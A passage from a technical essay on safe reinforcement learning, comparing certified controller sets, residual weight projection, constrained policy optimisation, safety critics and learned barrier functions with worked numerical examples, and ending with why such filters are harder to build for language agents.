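The size of a departure from the reference matters very little here. At 10 m and 2 m/s, suppose the reference controller coasts while a new policy accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second. The robot is then 7 m from the wall at 4 m/s and can still stop with 3 m to spare. The filter would cut this acceleration short after about half a second, but a larger α would allow the full second. At 1 m and 2 m/s, the reference brakes at 2 m/s² and stops exactly at the wall. A new policy that brakes at 1.98 m/s² hits the wall at 0.2 m/s. A cap of 0.02 m/s² on departures would forbid the harmless acceleration but allow the slightly weaker braking that causes the collision.

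### Choosing among certified controllers

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, use invariant sets to restrict what a policy can choose. Their learner picks a quadcopter's controller from a finite list rather than setting the motor commands directly. Each controller keeps the quadcopter's tracking error within a safe set. If they all keep the same set invariant, even random exploration is safe. Establishing this requires an accurate model of the flight dynamics, because each controller works by cancelling those dynamics.

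In simulation, Tsai and colleagues compared the trained policy with three others that chose partly or entirely at random, over 40 ten-second flights each. No flight ended unsafely, and the steepest pitch was 18 to 19 degrees under every policy. Training did improve the flying, as the trained policy earned more reward than the random one and switched controllers about 27 times per flight, compared with 987. No failures in 40 flights is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, so the safety claim depends mainly on the proof.

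The proof has a gap because it gives each controller its own Lyapunov function, and switching between stable controllers can be unstable. The earlier system, which halves two variables at each step and then adds twice the old value of the second to the first, is stable. So is its mirror image, which adds twice the old value of the first to the second. But alternating between them makes the state grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. A single Lyapunov function that every controller on the list lowers would close the gap. The random policy switched at almost every step without trouble, so the problem may not arise for this quadcopter.

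### Projecting a residual's weights

Cao and colleagues constrain the weights of a residual policy. Engineers need a controller that already stabilises the system, a Lyapunov function for it, and a way to score the safety of a run. The residual starts at zero, and each update then works as follows:

1. An ordinary training step proposes new weights.
2. The algorithm runs the controller with those weights and scores its safety.
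3. It uses this and other recent proposals to estimate how the scores vary with the weights, and adds a margin that grows with the square of the change.
4. It finds the combination of recent proposals that is closest to the new one while staying within the estimated safe region.
5. It tests the result. If any score breaks its limit, it enlarges the margin and returns to step 4.

Each accepted controller has passed the test, so if the first controller is safe, the later ones are too, although only on the sampled runs. Step 2 runs the proposed weights before anyone knows whether they are safe, so for a real robot it should happen in a simulator.

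Cao and colleagues tested the method on a system much like the braking robot, with a position, a speed and limited force. They trained the residual to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, which on its own failed to bring the system to its target from a substantial part of the state space. The trained controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still recover from the states that the original controller could handle. The test demonstrates the projection well, although the system has only two state variables.

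### Limiting expected cost

Many developers have neither a Lyapunov function nor a list of certified controllers. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires only a cost signal, such as 1 for each step in the unsafe set, and a limit d on the expected total cost. Each update maximises a surrogate reward subject to limits on a linear approximation of the cost and on the KL divergence from the current policy.

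The cost estimate shares the surrogate's weakness described earlier. For an update that satisfies the estimated constraint exactly, the guarantee is

expected cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the cap on average KL divergence and γ is the discount factor. The number ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action before the current policy resumes. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01 nats, the extra term is 1,400 times ε. If a run's total cost is at most 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0007.

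CPO has an advantage over a KL cap alone because its cost limit stays fixed while the policy drifts, and each new batch of runs can be used to check whether the policy still meets it. But the limit applies to the average cost. An expected cost of 0.01 could mean a cost of 1 in every hundredth run or 10,000 in one run in a million, and a batch of a few thousand runs would probably miss the rare, high-cost run. Cao and colleagues also note that methods of this type typically don't ensure the safety of individual trajectories during training.

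### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates how much harm will follow from an action. For the insulin pump, it might estimate the chance of seriously low blood sugar today if the pump gives a certain dose now and follows the reference policy afterwards. The pump could then withhold any dose whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

A threshold at each step brings back the original problem. Even with a perfect critic, a 1% risk at each of the pump's decisions again adds up to a serious low on 94% of days. The developer should instead limit the total. At each step, the critic can estimate how much the chosen dose raises the risk above that of the reference policy's own choice. By Kakade and Langford's identity, the average sum of these rises along the new policy's runs is exactly the increase in the probability of harm. If the pump stops deviating before the estimated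 sum exceeds a budget B, and every risk estimate is within η of the truth, then

h ≤ h_ref + B + 2Tη

where h is again the probability of harm. This budget counts only deviations that raise the risk, so a harmless change uses none of it, unlike a KL budget. But the critic has to be extremely accurate. An error of 0.001 in each estimate could add 58 percentage points over the pump's day. An optimiser makes this worst case more likely, because it tends to find the actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

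### Barriers with learned parts

For the robot and the wall, one formula gives the spare distance. For more complicated systems, Derajić computes it by working backwards from the obstacles to find every state from which a collision is unavoidable. The reachable-set tools discussed earlier work forwards from the starting states. The backward calculation is practical only for up to about five or six state variables and takes seconds to minutes, which is too slow for a robot that keeps discovering new obstacles. Derajić therefore trains a network in advance on many computed examples.

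The network estimates a correction, which the system subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle to get the spare distance. In the wall example, the correction is the stopping distance. The network's final layer can't produce a negative correction, so no training error can make the system treat a state inside a detected obstacle as safe. But the network can still underestimate the correction. At 0.9 m from the wall and 2 m/s, if it estimated a stopping distance of 0.8 m, the system would calculate 0.1 m to spare when a collision is already unavoidable.

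In tests with a real delivery robot, a simple planner avoided collisions in 2 of 10 obstacle layouts on its own and in all 10 with the learned filter. The estimated barrier value occasionally fell slightly below zero, where the theoretical guarantee does not apply, and padding around the obstacles provided the remaining protection. In a simulated forest, a quadrotor reached its goal in 91.5% of runs with the learned barrier and 58.5% with a hand-designed one. With tree sizes not used in training, the rates were 90.5% and 45.0%. Some of the remaining failures were collisions, and others were timeouts in which the quadrotor stayed safe but never reached its goal.

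Several errors lie outside the network. The sensors must detect each obstacle while the robot can still avoid it, so even with a perfect barrier, the robot may hit a person who steps out from behind a shelf. In crowds, Derajić combines a separate barrier for each pedestrian, but a robot that could avoid either of two people might be unable to avoid both. The equations of motion must also be accurate. If the braking robot's brakes slow it at only 1.8 m/s² instead of 2, it hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s from a state that the filter classifies as safe.

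*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors in the equations. Its controller learns an unknown disturbance, such as wind, during flight. It compares its recent predictions with measurements and takes a high percentile of the errors as a margin, a technique called conformal prediction. The filter then requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within that margin of the prediction. When the predictions are poor, the margin widens and the quadrotor keeps further away.

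They flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles, against a wind of 7.6 m/s, and set the margin to cover 90% of prediction errors. The results are averages over five trials, and the ranges cover two versions of each method:

| Controller | Share of time too close | Average distance from the safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust barrier with a worst-case margin | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
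| Adaptive barriers with a simple disturbance model | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural barrier, trained in flight | 0.38–1.43% | 0.16–0.18 m |
| Neural barrier, trained beforehand | 0.41–1.38% | 0.12–0.14 m |

The neural barrier is a reasonable compromise between caution and efficiency, but it did not keep the quadrotor safe throughout. The version that began training after only about four seconds of data had the deepest violations of any controller.

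The 90% in Pan and colleagues' guarantee applies to each prediction, although they describe the guarantee as safety at all times with a chosen probability. A 150-second flight at 100 decisions per second has 15,000 predictions. To guarantee 90% for the whole flight by adding up the chances of error, the controller would need a miss rate of about 1 in 150,000 per prediction. It keeps only 120 recent errors, too few for conformal prediction to give a finite margin for miss rates below about 1 in 121. A missed prediction is often harmless, because the quadrotor may be far from an obstacle or the wind may be pushing it away, but that depends on the flight and is not part of the guarantee.

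The flights also used an approximate margin. Pan and colleagues prove a stricter one, which assumes known limits on how quickly the disturbance and the trajectory can change. In simulations with a single obstacle and online adaptation, the robot stayed an average of 1.1 to 2.6 m from the obstacle with the stricter margin, compared with 0.16 to 0.36 m with the approximate one. The stricter margin therefore removes much of the benefit of learning the disturbance.

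### Why language agents are harder

A robot's safety filter needs a description of the current state, a model of how each action changes it, and a boundary around the unsafe states. For an agent that handles a company's email, the state includes who has read which messages, whether backups exist, and what the recipients are likely to do next. The agent can observe only part of this, and nobody has equations for how a person will respond to an email.

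The unsafe set is also hard to specify. Sending a salary file to the payroll manager is routine, but sending it to everyone else is a leak. Dhodapkar and Pishori's tool-based labels could not distinguish the two. A physical barrier works partly because distance and speed change gradually, which gives the filter time to act. But a single command can take an agent from an ordinary state to permanent data loss, so a filter would have to predict each command's result before allowing it.

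Developers can still use invariant sets for narrow parts of the problem. Suppose an agent has $100 to spend, and the payment system rejects any purchase larger than the remaining balance. The states with a balance of zero or more form an invariant set, because no sequence of purchases can make the balance negative. Read-only access to a database protects its records in the same way. These limits hold however the agent's policy changes, but they cover only the harms the developer thought of, so the agent could still spend $90 on the wrong thing.

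A learned critic could cover more kinds of harm, but it would need examples of them and would make mistakes, like the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested.

### Keeping a per-step limit as well

A per-step limit needs none of this information. A developer can calculate a KL penalty from the outputs of two networks, without a model of the world or a list of harms. Capping a robot's residual takes one line of code. The limit also gives some protection against harms nobody has specified, as long as the reference policy rarely causes them and the total deviation stays small.

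It can also make the other methods more reliable, because critics, learned barriers and disturbance models are usually most accurate in situations like those in their training data. Similarly, the safety estimates in Cao and colleagues' projection are valid only for small changes to the weights, and they find that starting from the trusted controller keeps learning in a region where these estimates are more stable.

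Suppose a critic is unreliable in situations that the reference policy meets in one run in a million. With a cap of 0.001 nats in every state, the new policy could meet them in at most 1.2% of 100-step runs but up to 76% of 10,000-step runs, by the two-outcome inequality. For long runs, the developer would need to cap the total over the run as well, or have the system ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations, as the pessimistic imitator does.

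The developer should first apply the per-step cap to the policy's proposed action, then let the safety filter change the result as much as necessary. If the cap came last and the reference controller braked too gently near a wall, the cap could prevent the filter from braking hard enough to stop.
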